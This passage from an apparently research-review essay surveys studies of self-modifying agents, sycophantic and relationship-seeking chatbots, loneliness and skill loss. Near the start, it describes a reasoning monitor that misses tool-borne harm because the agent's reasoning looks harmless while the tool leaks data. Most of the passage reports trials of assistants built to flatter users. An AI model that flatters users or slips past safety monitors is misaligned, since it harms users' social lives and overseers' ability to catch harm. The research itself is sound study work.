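Another approach is to inspect what an agent saves. Mao and colleagues built a system called SafeEvolve that removes unsafe steps when an agent writes a skill, and retires skills that later lead to harm. With two learning methods on the agent OpenClaw, it reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks, but task completion fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a gentler version, harm occurred in 5.3% of tasks and the agent completed 52.0%. An existing security add-on, SecureClaw, did better than the gentler version on both measures, with 4.7% and 60.0%. Harm occurred in only six, eight and seven of the 150 test tasks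 respectively, so the experiment cannot show which system is safest.

Das and colleagues monitored the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools. When the fault is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning can look harmless while the tool leaks data.

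Shao and colleagues also recommend that developers log every change an agent makes to itself, test changes before they take effect, and keep earlier versions to return to. They did not test this advice, but it has a clear advantage when the model's parameters stay fixed, because developers can restore the original agent by deleting its saved notes and tools. Doing so also erases what the agent has learned. A developer who keeps the original can run both versions through the same safety tests every month to measure drift before deciding what to delete.

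## What weeks with a flattering or personalised assistant do to users

Researchers can't compare a user with an unchanged copy, as they can with an agent, so they use randomised trials. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. This tests the effect of using AI at all, because people who stop lose the flattery, the saved time and the instant answers together. To measure the effect of flattery alone, researchers have to give everyone an assistant, keep the amount of use the same and change only how the assistant behaves.

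### Changing only the assistant's behaviour

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used this design in five studies with 3,075 people. All five were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Every assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The sycophantic one had instructions to agree with and support the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned the user's views. Their instructions on tone and formatting were identical.

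The neutral assistant is the most important comparison. If people with a sycophantic assistant differ from people with a challenging one, the cause could be the affirmation or the absence of criticism. Comparing the sycophantic assistant with a neutral one isolates the effect of affirmation. But GPT-4o tends to affirm users even without instructions, so the researchers had a language model remove the affirming phrases from each neutral reply before the participant saw it. This editing may also have changed other things, such as how warm the replies felt.

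If people return more often to an assistant that flatters them, a trial that fixes the amount of use will underestimate the effect of flattery, because people will get more of it outside the trial.

### Five studies of sycophantic advice

In the first study, 228 people reported what support they wanted when they needed advice. They wanted understanding and care (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an assistant. They rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one on understanding and care (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), but not on information. A sycophantic assistant therefore seems to provide the kinds of support people usually want from those close to them.

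In the third study, 592 people talked to an assistant and then predicted how a conversation about the same situation would go with a friend, relative or partner. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, they expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

The fourth study, a three-week randomised trial, assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user's plan might be unwise, because uncritical support could do the most harm there. The assistants had no memory of earlier sessions. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

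| Outcome in the sycophantic group | Effect size d | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap between seeking advice from the AI and from close others | 0.19 | Yes |
| Lower satisfaction with real social interactions | 0.20 | Yes |
| Smaller gap between feeling understood by the AI and by people | 0.25 | Yes |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
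| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | No |

These effects are small. Average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. With a d of 0.2, a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

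Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because the AI made them feel almost as understood as their friends and family did. The narrowing of that gap statistically accounts for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This is weaker evidence than the trial's main comparisons, because the researchers assigned people to assistants but did not control how understood they felt, so something else could have affected both that feeling and their satisfaction. In a separate study of 1,099 people, they found that one conversation with sycophantic advice did not make people think worse of whoever they were in conflict with.

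The satisfaction result calls for some caution. The researchers had planned to measure satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome. They also compared the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one, so the sycophantic assistant may have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it. A comparison with the people who had no assistant would help to show which happened.

The null results don't rule out small effects. With about 340 people in each group, the margin of error on d is roughly 0.15. The true effect on time spent with others could therefore be a reduction of up to about 0.18, nearly as large as the effect on satisfaction.

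In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabelled assistants and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Telling an immediate effect from a cumulative one

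An effect that a three-week trial finds is not necessarily one that took three weeks to develop. To separate the two, researchers measure the same outcome repeatedly and fit an equation such as

Y = β₀ + β₁C + β₂t + β₃(C × t) + noise.

Y is the outcome, C is 1 for the sycophantic assistant and 0 for the neutral one, and t is the number of sessions since the first. β₁ is the immediate effect, measured as the difference between the groups after the first session. β₂ is the change per session with the neutral assistant. β₃ is how much the difference between the groups grows with each session, and is the only cumulative part of the effect.

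Ibrahim and colleagues write that over three weeks, users became nearly as likely to seek advice from the sycophantic AI as from people close to them. However, the difference from the neutral group appeared early and then persisted. Users were asked about this only once a week, so the earliest answers came after about four conversations and can't show whether one conversation was enough to produce the difference. Users also consistently found the sycophantic AI more helpful and felt better after talking to it, but these ratings stayed flat or declined slightly over the sessions.

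The only rating that rose over the sessions was how well people felt the AI understood them. It started higher and rose faster in the sycophantic group, even though the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations. The finding about effort comes from the third study, in which each person had a single conversation, although the paper's full title ends with "over time".

An immediate effect that lasts can still do harm for as long as someone uses the assistant. But a large single-session experiment could probably detect it, and there is less reason to expect a year of use to make it much worse.

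### Four weeks with a model that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer and larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the model's behaviour by adding a multiple λ of a fixed direction to its activations, using five values of λ from −1 to 1. The model was warm and personal and claimed to have feelings and experiences when λ was positive, and was cold and formal when λ was negative. This method is harder for users to undo than an instruction, which a model may abandon if a user asks it to act more like a tool.

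Chance also decided whether people discussed emotional subjects or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

People at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. With each later session, the rating of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points and the rating of the others rose by 0.19, so β₁ in the equation above is 11 and β₃ is −0.36. After 19 more sessions, the difference is about 4 points (11 − 0.36 × 19), a fall of 62%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who train models on users' first impressions will overestimate how much users like such behaviour in the long run.

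Attachment, by contrast, seemed to grow. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose by 1.9 points per week on average, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking models. By the fourth week, the difference in how fast it rose added up to about 3.7 points between the two most extreme versions. But most of the overall rise came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good rather than just for the week, so it may reflect a reaction to the end of the study more than attachment that had grown week by week.

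This weakness also affects the study's most worrying result. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants became sadder about endings while liking the model less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. They classified participants only by the direction of each change, so even a tiny increase in sadness counts.

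To see what repeated use adds, the researchers ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had only one session. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points and their belief that AI is conscious by 4.9 points, while a single session had no statistically significant effect on either. But the trials also differed in timing. People in the first trial answered these questions just after their last session, while people in the second answered about a month after their only one. The effects may build up over many sessions, or one session may have an effect that wears off within a month. A third group, with one session just before the final survey, would separate the two explanations.

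Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed emotional subjects ended up with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations did not help and that the political ones helped slightly.

The trial cannot separate warmth from sycophancy, because the model's sycophancy score rose with λ, from 36.9% to 88.6% when the researchers tested a slightly wider range of −1.5 to 1.5. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the only measure that grew was how understood participants felt. Participants in the British trial felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with relationship-seeking versions. The two trials may have measured different experiences, since they used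 different models and half of the British participants were discussing politics, but the evidence that people feel increasingly understood by a flattering assistant comes from only one of them.

### Five days with an assistant that knows the user

A memory profile can make a model much more sycophantic, so personalised assistants might have larger effects on users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this over five days with 992 people, who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing their relationships with a chatbot. The study compared a chatbot without personal information, one with summaries of the earlier sessions, and one with a profile from a long questionnaire.

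With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more useful and competent, and reported more intimate conversations. None of these trends differed significantly between the groups. In the equation, β₂ was positive and β₃ was close to zero. Personalisation also did not significantly change how much people regretted sharing information, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from the AI in a test of over-reliance.

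Repeated use may have caused the shared trends, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't rule out other causes, such as growing used to the daily survey. The content of the conversations also seems to matter. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed a 28-day study of 981 people, apparently the same trial as Fang and colleagues'. They found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans to AI only when the conversations became personal.

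A few outcomes did differ between the groups in the DeepMind trial. People shared more pieces of personal information with each session, and the number grew faster when the chatbot had memory, by about 0.1 per session. This may be a cumulative effect of memory, but it is small and comes from an exploratory analysis. Participants whose chatbot had memory did not report more intimate conversations than the other groups, so they may not have noticed that they were sharing more.

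After the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the questionnaire). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that it feels intrusive when a chatbot seems to know you too soon. That cannot explain the result for the chatbot with memory, because it had nothing to remember in the first session. The researchers acknowledge that its instruction to personalise replies may be the cause instead. The gap later narrowed for people with the questionnaire-based chatbot.

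At the end of the trial, the questionnaire group was also more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalisation (d = 0.29). The researchers think a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so it is less of a substitute for people. This explanation is speculative, and the trial did not test it.

The null results rule out only fairly large effects. Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect a d of 0.3 with 380 people per group but ended up with about 330, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those of sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues had about 1,000 people using a model with memory and 1,000 using one without, and memory still had no significant effect on how much people liked the model or on their health. People did notice the memory, rating how well the model remembered them at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without.

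There is good evidence that memory changes models' responses, but little evidence so far that it changes users over days or weeks. Neither trial used a memory built up over months or drawn from someone's emails. Ibrahim and colleagues did vary sycophancy directly, but they gave their assistants no memory, so their results may understate the effect of a commercial assistant that both flatters its users and has detailed information about them.

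### Small effects on a very large number of people

An effect with a d of 0.2 would hardly matter to most individuals, but it could matter a great deal across a population. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*). Suppose that 50 million of them regularly ask it for personal advice, and that sycophancy lowers these users' satisfaction with their social lives by 0.2 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the share of them below the level that once marked the least satisfied 5% would rise to 7.4%, an increase of 1.2 million people.

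This calculation assumes that the effect is the same size for everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that it was concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, but their trial could barely detect an average effect of 0.2, so it was too small to rule out differences between such groups. The calculation also compares an assistant instructed to be sycophantic with one whose affirming phrases were removed. Most commercial assistants are probably somewhere in between, so making them neutral would have a smaller effect.

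The effects may also fade. People in the British trial got used to the model's warmth, and a user who tires of flattery can switch to another assistant or learn to discount the praise.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives some support to this more optimistic view. They had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest or share money, with or without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but it still moved people away from that leaning by 0.22 standard deviations on average, probably because it also told them things they had not considered. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not make choices more extreme than they were without a chatbot. People who used AI at least weekly outside the experiment moved further from their initial leaning than others did, whereas one would expect the opposite if regular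 use made people more vulnerable to flattery. But frequent users differ from others in many ways, and choosing investments is very different from deciding whether to forgive a friend.

Participants in that experiment also enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 54.6% chose sycophancy, but the alternative offered almost no affirmation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People may like a moderate amount of affirmation. Kirk and colleagues found something similar for relationship-seeking, which was most appealing at a λ of 0.5, not far above the 0.28 they estimated for the median model released in 2025. If people do like moderate affirmation, companies have little commercial reason to make their assistants either much more flattering or neutral.

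None of the trials lasted long enough to settle whether the effects fade. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the main effects appeared early and did not clearly grow, so the simplest prediction is that they would be about the same size after a year. But they could shrink if people get used to flattery, or grow if people who find their friends less satisfying take months to start seeing them less. The second possibility would fit the trial's results, which showed lower satisfaction but no change in time spent with others.

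Longer trials that change only an assistant's behaviour are rare and can be very small. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied the empathy of an exercise coach for six weeks, but with only 13 people. A cheaper first step would be to resurvey participants in a three-week trial a few months later, after they have gone back to using whatever assistant they like. If the difference in satisfaction had disappeared, the effect would seem to depend on continued exposure. If it had grown, three weeks of flattery would have started a change that continued without it.

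## Whether months of personal conversation with chatbots make people lonelier

Some studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness, others that they increase it, and others that they make no difference. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies used different comparison groups and measured loneliness at different times. The randomised trials lasted four weeks at most, so the evidence on months of use comes from repeated surveys.

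### Four weeks in which everyone had a chatbot

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Each condition had about 109 people, and participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot in total. The researchers measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. They found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

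All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial could compare voice with text but could not compare using a chatbot with not using one. The lack of significant differences between the groups therefore does not mean that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. If a month of conversation had made everyone equally lonelier, the groups would still have had similar scores.

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of their assigned condition. The researchers randomly assigned how people talked to the chatbot but not how long they used it, so this result is only a correlation. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may feel lonelier and also start talking to the chatbot for an hour every night. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not account for this, because the break-up came later.

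In their first abstract, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues wrote that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but that this advantage shrank with heavy use. They also wrote that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. The revised abstract makes none of these claims.

How the researchers handled usage time may explain part of the change. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, links voice to better well-being in the same trial "when controlling for usage duration". But people chose how long to use the chatbot after the researchers had assigned them to voice or text. Comparing people with the same usage therefore partly undoes the randomisation. If voice makes people talk for longer, someone who talks for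 20 minutes a day by text is unusually keen, while someone who does so by voice is typical.

Chance findings are also likely in a trial with so many conditions. Each of the two voices can be compared with text, and two kinds of conversation with the third. That makes four comparisons on each of four outcomes, or 16 in total. If nothing had an effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be 56%.

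Phang and colleagues also studied about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode over three months. Users joined this group if they were among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on any given day, and they stayed in it afterward. The researchers used automated classifiers to detect emotional content in more than 3 million conversations from these users and a random sample of other voice users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

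Three months is longer than any of the trials lasted, but the survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether anyone became lonelier. Selecting heavy users also makes any trend in their use harder to interpret. Someone who normally sends 50 messages a day might send 400 on one terrible night and be selected as a heavy user. Their use would then appear to fall sharply, although they had only returned to normal.

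### Assigning people to talk, or to stop

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports by far the largest controlled trial of whether personal conversations with AI make people lonelier. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). All were adults in France. The researchers asked half of them to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The others carried on as usual.

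People in the conversation group became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. They also reported more depressed mood and ate dinner alone more often. But they rated the conversations as pleasant, so asking users whether they enjoyed the chatbot would not have revealed the harm.

The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). The main equation, slightly simplified, is

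Y₂ = α + βT + γY₁ + θX + noise.

Y₁ and Y₂ are a person's loneliness before and after the four weeks, T is 1 for people asked to have the conversations and 0 for the rest, X stands for characteristics such as age and household size, and β is the effect of the request. The analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they ignored the request, which avoids comparing keen users with reluctant ones. However, this means β understates the effect of the conversations themselves. If the conversations raised loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and only 60% of the people asked had them, β would be about 0.06.

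Fréget and colleagues designed their study to detect effects as small as about 0.06 standard deviations, assuming 8,000 people finished it, so a statistically significant harm could still be very small.

The plan set out opposing predictions that conversations with AI might help people work through their problems and encourage them to see others, or might encourage rumination and replace human company. The results fit the negative predictions better. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out or call a friend.

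However, the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of discussing one's feelings every day. Writing about one's worries every evening for a month might make some people feel worse even without a chatbot. People in the conversation group also knew what they had been asked to do, and a month of personal conversations with a machine could make them notice their loneliness more. It is harder to explain this way why they ate dinner alone more often, although participants reported that themselves too.

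Zhao and colleagues instead took AI assistants away from 625 people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Those who gave up the assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for one day (p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after the trial, they were still using ChatGPT less than before, and the difference in loneliness remained.

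Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.7% of these participants. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. So AI may reduce human contact even when people don't use it for company.

This trial provides weaker evidence than the French result. Loneliness was one of several main outcomes, and a p-value of 0.03 is not very convincing when researchers test several. People could earn $80 for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day, and 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. The effect might grow over time, but early adopters also differ from newer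 users in other ways.

### Smaller trials with other comparisons

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

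People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano propose that seeing a chatbot as humanlike is what allows it to affect people's social lives. But their main measure of impact was how far an answer was from neutral, so someone who found Replika very helpful and someone who found it very harmful got the same score. They also didn't control how humanlike Replika seemed to each person.

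UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes another trial, in which Ruo-Ning Li's team at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and chatting with Sam worked no better than writing in the journal.

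Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it, which they can't do with a chatbot. A simpler explanation is that a new student who texts another student for two weeks may gain an acquaintance on campus. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep up the habit after the study.

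Neither of these trials contradicts the French one, because each had roughly 90 to 100 people per group, too few to reliably detect effects smaller than about d = 0.4.

### Why other experiments find that chatbots help

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in favour of chatbots in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They first analysed reviews of companion apps (50,000 reviews, according to De Freitas in To Vima) and found signs that the apps helped lonely users. In an experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos.

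A week-long study completed by 922 people gave similar results. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review on an app maker's website, reports that on four of the seven days, people were significantly less lonely after talking to the chatbot than people in the control condition. Feeling heard by the chatbot explained more of the benefit than how well the chatbot performed. Moen also cites an earlier analysis of 14 studies in which conversational programs reduced loneliness by a moderate amount, though most of those studies were tiny and had a high risk of bias.

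| Trial | People | Days | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, week-long study | 922 | 7 | Control condition | Lower just after chatting, on four days |
| UBC Psychology | 296 | 14 | Journal, or texting a student | Same as journal; only texting a student reduced it |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 | One day without AI | Lower after two weeks without AI |
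| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 | Usual life | Higher |

De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt just after a conversation, while the French trial asked about loneliness at the end of a month. Both results can be true of the same person. Suppose someone rates their loneliness at 60 out of 100, and each evening's conversation lowers it by 10 points until the next morning. Suppose the conversations also displace some human contact, which raises their usual level by half a point a day. After a week, they score 53.5 just after a conversation, compared with 60 if they had never used a chatbot. By day 20 they score 60 after a conversation, the same as without a chatbot. By day 28 they score 74 before the conversation and 64 after it, so each conversation still makes them feel less lonely, but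 they are lonelier than they would have been without the chatbot.

These numbers are invented, but the student trial found part of this pattern. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but two weeks of chatting didn't make them less lonely. De Freitas and colleagues say the effect of much longer use is an open question.

Whether a chatbot seems to help with loneliness also depends on what it is compared with. It can be better than watching YouTube, no better than keeping a journal and worse than talking with a fellow student. The relevant comparison for each person is what they would otherwise do with the time. An evening with a chatbot may leave someone lonelier than dinner with a friend would have, but less lonely than watching videos alone.

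For the same reason, people with little human contact might benefit more than the average French adult. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This is weak evidence because the programme had no comparison group, and people who join when they are especially lonely may improve anyway. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, also thinks chatbots could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

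Other evidence suggests the opposite. Moen describes a survey of 1,200 Chinese college students in three rounds about eight weeks apart. Students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely in the next round, but they also became more anxious about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. The benefit appeared only in students who already had strong support from other people. The French research institute Crédoc found that people who use AI for emotional support have more active social lives than average but still feel lonely.

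### Asking people repeatedly for two weeks

Repeated sampling, in which researchers ask people brief questions many times during ordinary life, can show both short-term relief and slower change in the same person. Participants do not have to remember how they felt last week. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 102 adults who had already used role-play companions, which are chatbots that play a fixed character.

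For seven days, participants talked to characters on a platform modelled on Character.AI. After every five minutes of conversation, up to three times a day, the platform prompted them to report their mood by choosing an emoji. They then spent seven days without the characters. They filled in a standard depression questionnaire before the study and after each week.

Deng and colleagues sorted participants into a healthy group and three vulnerable groups by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. The healthy group stayed relatively stable. The vulnerable groups felt better while they used the companions, but their emotions fluctuated more, and in some cases their depressive symptoms worsened after they stopped. Deng and colleagues conclude that short-term relief can hide longer-term deterioration.

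Another possibility is that the companions were helping and people felt worse without them. Under either explanation, symptoms would worsen in the second week. A group that used the companions for both weeks could help distinguish the two explanations, but the study had no such group. It also split 102 people into four groups, so each group's results rest on about 25 people on average.

Another weakness is that the study measured mood only during conversations, so nobody recorded how participants felt in the morning or at any point in the second week. It also measured loneliness only at the start, so while it supports the idea that relief and decline can coexist, it provides no direct evidence that companions make people lonelier.

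### Following people for a year

In a survey of nearly 3,300 people, those who used AI for personal conversation were often lonelier and more isolated than those who did not (Bükow, 2025, *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*, University of Hamburg). Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

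Folk and Dunn surveyed people in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. Hedrih reports that in any given period, 26% to 30% of them had used chatbots for social purposes, which included advice on life decisions as well as companionship.

A cross-lagged model uses such surveys to estimate both directions at once. If L is loneliness, U is social use of chatbots, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark two consecutive surveys, the equations are

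L₂ = a₁ + b₁L₁ + cU₁ + noise

U₂ = a₂ + b₂U₁ + dL₁ + noise.

The coefficient c describes whether people who use chatbots more become lonelier than others who were equally lonely at the start. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their loneliness at 4 in January, but only Ana talks to chatbots. If people like Ana average 4.5 in May and people like Ben still average 4, c is positive. The coefficient d describes whether lonelier people increase their use more than others who used chatbots equally often at the start. If Carla and Dev both use chatbots once a week in January, but Carla is lonelier and uses them more than Dev by May, that is evidence for a positive d.

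Loneliness and chatbot use need not spiral upwards even if c and d are both positive. Suppose we measure both as departures from a person's usual level, with b₁ and b₂ equal to 0.3 and c and d equal to 0.1. Someone who is 2 points lonelier than usual in January will, on average, be 0.6 points lonelier than usual in May and use chatbots 0.2 points more. By September the extra loneliness is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.20 points, only 0.02 more than it would have been without any effect of chatbots. If b₁ and b₂ both equal b, the departures keep growing only if b + √(cd) is greater than 1. In Folk and Dunn's surveys, average social use of chatbots did not change significantly over the year, so there was no sign of a widespread spiral.

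Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. They first used a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their chatbot use felt more isolated later. They then used a broader and more stable measure of social connection. Less connected people again turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

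The two measures may capture different things. Someone can feel emotionally cut off while still having friends and belonging to a community, and chatbots might affect the feeling before they affect the friendships. It is also harder to detect what affects a measure that changes little from one survey to the next.

Measurement error could also explain this result. A single question is a noisy measure of loneliness, so two people who give the same answer in January may not be equally lonely. The lonelier one is more likely to have turned to a chatbot already, and is also more likely to report greater loneliness in May. The statistical model would then show an effect of chatbot use even if there were none. A more reliable measure reduces this error, and the apparent effect disappeared when Folk and Dunn used a broader one. The first result could still be correct, but the evidence better supports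 the claim that lonely people turn to chatbots than the claim that chatbots make people lonelier.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, such as break-ups, and found that these did not predict more chatbot use later. This makes such events less likely to explain both changes, but the cause could still be a gradual loss of friends, which people wouldn't list as an event.

Heavy users may also differ from the average person in a general survey. In their two surveys of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, and that less interaction with other people accounted for part of the link. But with only two surveys, the study measured at least two of these three things at the same time, so it can't establish their order. Seeing friends less might make people feel worse, or the reverse. The French trial gives better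 evidence on what comes first, at least for the first month, because the request to talk to an AI came before the extra dinners alone.

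## How reliance on AI grows and what happens to human skills and institutions

People also give AI work they used to do themselves. Suppose a programmer lets an assistant find the errors in her code. She practises debugging less, so after a year she is slower at it and more likely to overlook a mistake in code the assistant wrote. Both changes give her more reason to hand over the next bug. A reliable assistant can make this worse, because she gets less practice at catching its failures.

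Someone who relies on AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may no longer need it. Researchers can detect a loss by testing experienced people before and after they start using AI, without letting them use it in either test. They can find out whether beginners fail to learn by comparing those who learn with AI to those who learn without it. Whether anyone still needs the skill depends less on the person than on how often the AI fails and who has to notice the failures.

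### How handing over tasks becomes a habit

A chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani shows how the habit of relying on AI can grow. According to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), 216 members of chess clubs, about half of them 18 or younger, trained at home for 12 weeks. An AI tutor gave all of them automatic tips at certain moments. One randomly chosen group could also ask for help at any time and see the best next move.

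These players used the extra help sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three to four moves, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. Their performance improved by 30%, compared with 64% in the other group, and a gap remained weeks after the training. They relied on the help knowingly, and one player said that using it would not win games against humans later on.

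Improvements in the AI are unlikely to explain the rise here, because the researchers chose chess partly to avoid the problem of changing models. Commercial assistants do keep improving, which gives people a good reason to hand over more. But the experiment does not show the whole loop. Players in both groups got better at chess, so declining skill cannot be why they asked for more help. They may have become bored, since many said the training was less enjoyable with the button. Both groups also had some AI help, so the experiment does not compare AI with ordinary practice.

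Some evidence suggests that people also get less practice at work when they use AI. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked software developers about 26 activities and experiences when they program with and without AI. With AI, they reported searching documentation much less, stepping through code with a debugger less and discussing problems with colleagues less. They also reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems independently, about as often as without AI. These are the developers' impressions, and nobody tested their skills.

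A randomized experiment gives better evidence that people understand less of what they produce with AI. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edits code directly or a chatbot that offers only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.8). Students who pasted the task into the prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. Most users still preferred the agent.

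The students then had to add features without the agent. Agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, the agent users did worse. That adjustment partly undoes the randomisation, so the finding of poorer understanding is more reliable. Poorer understanding matters most when someone has to spot an error the agent made.

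### Skills that learners never acquire

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known school experiment. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms in Turkey had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI.

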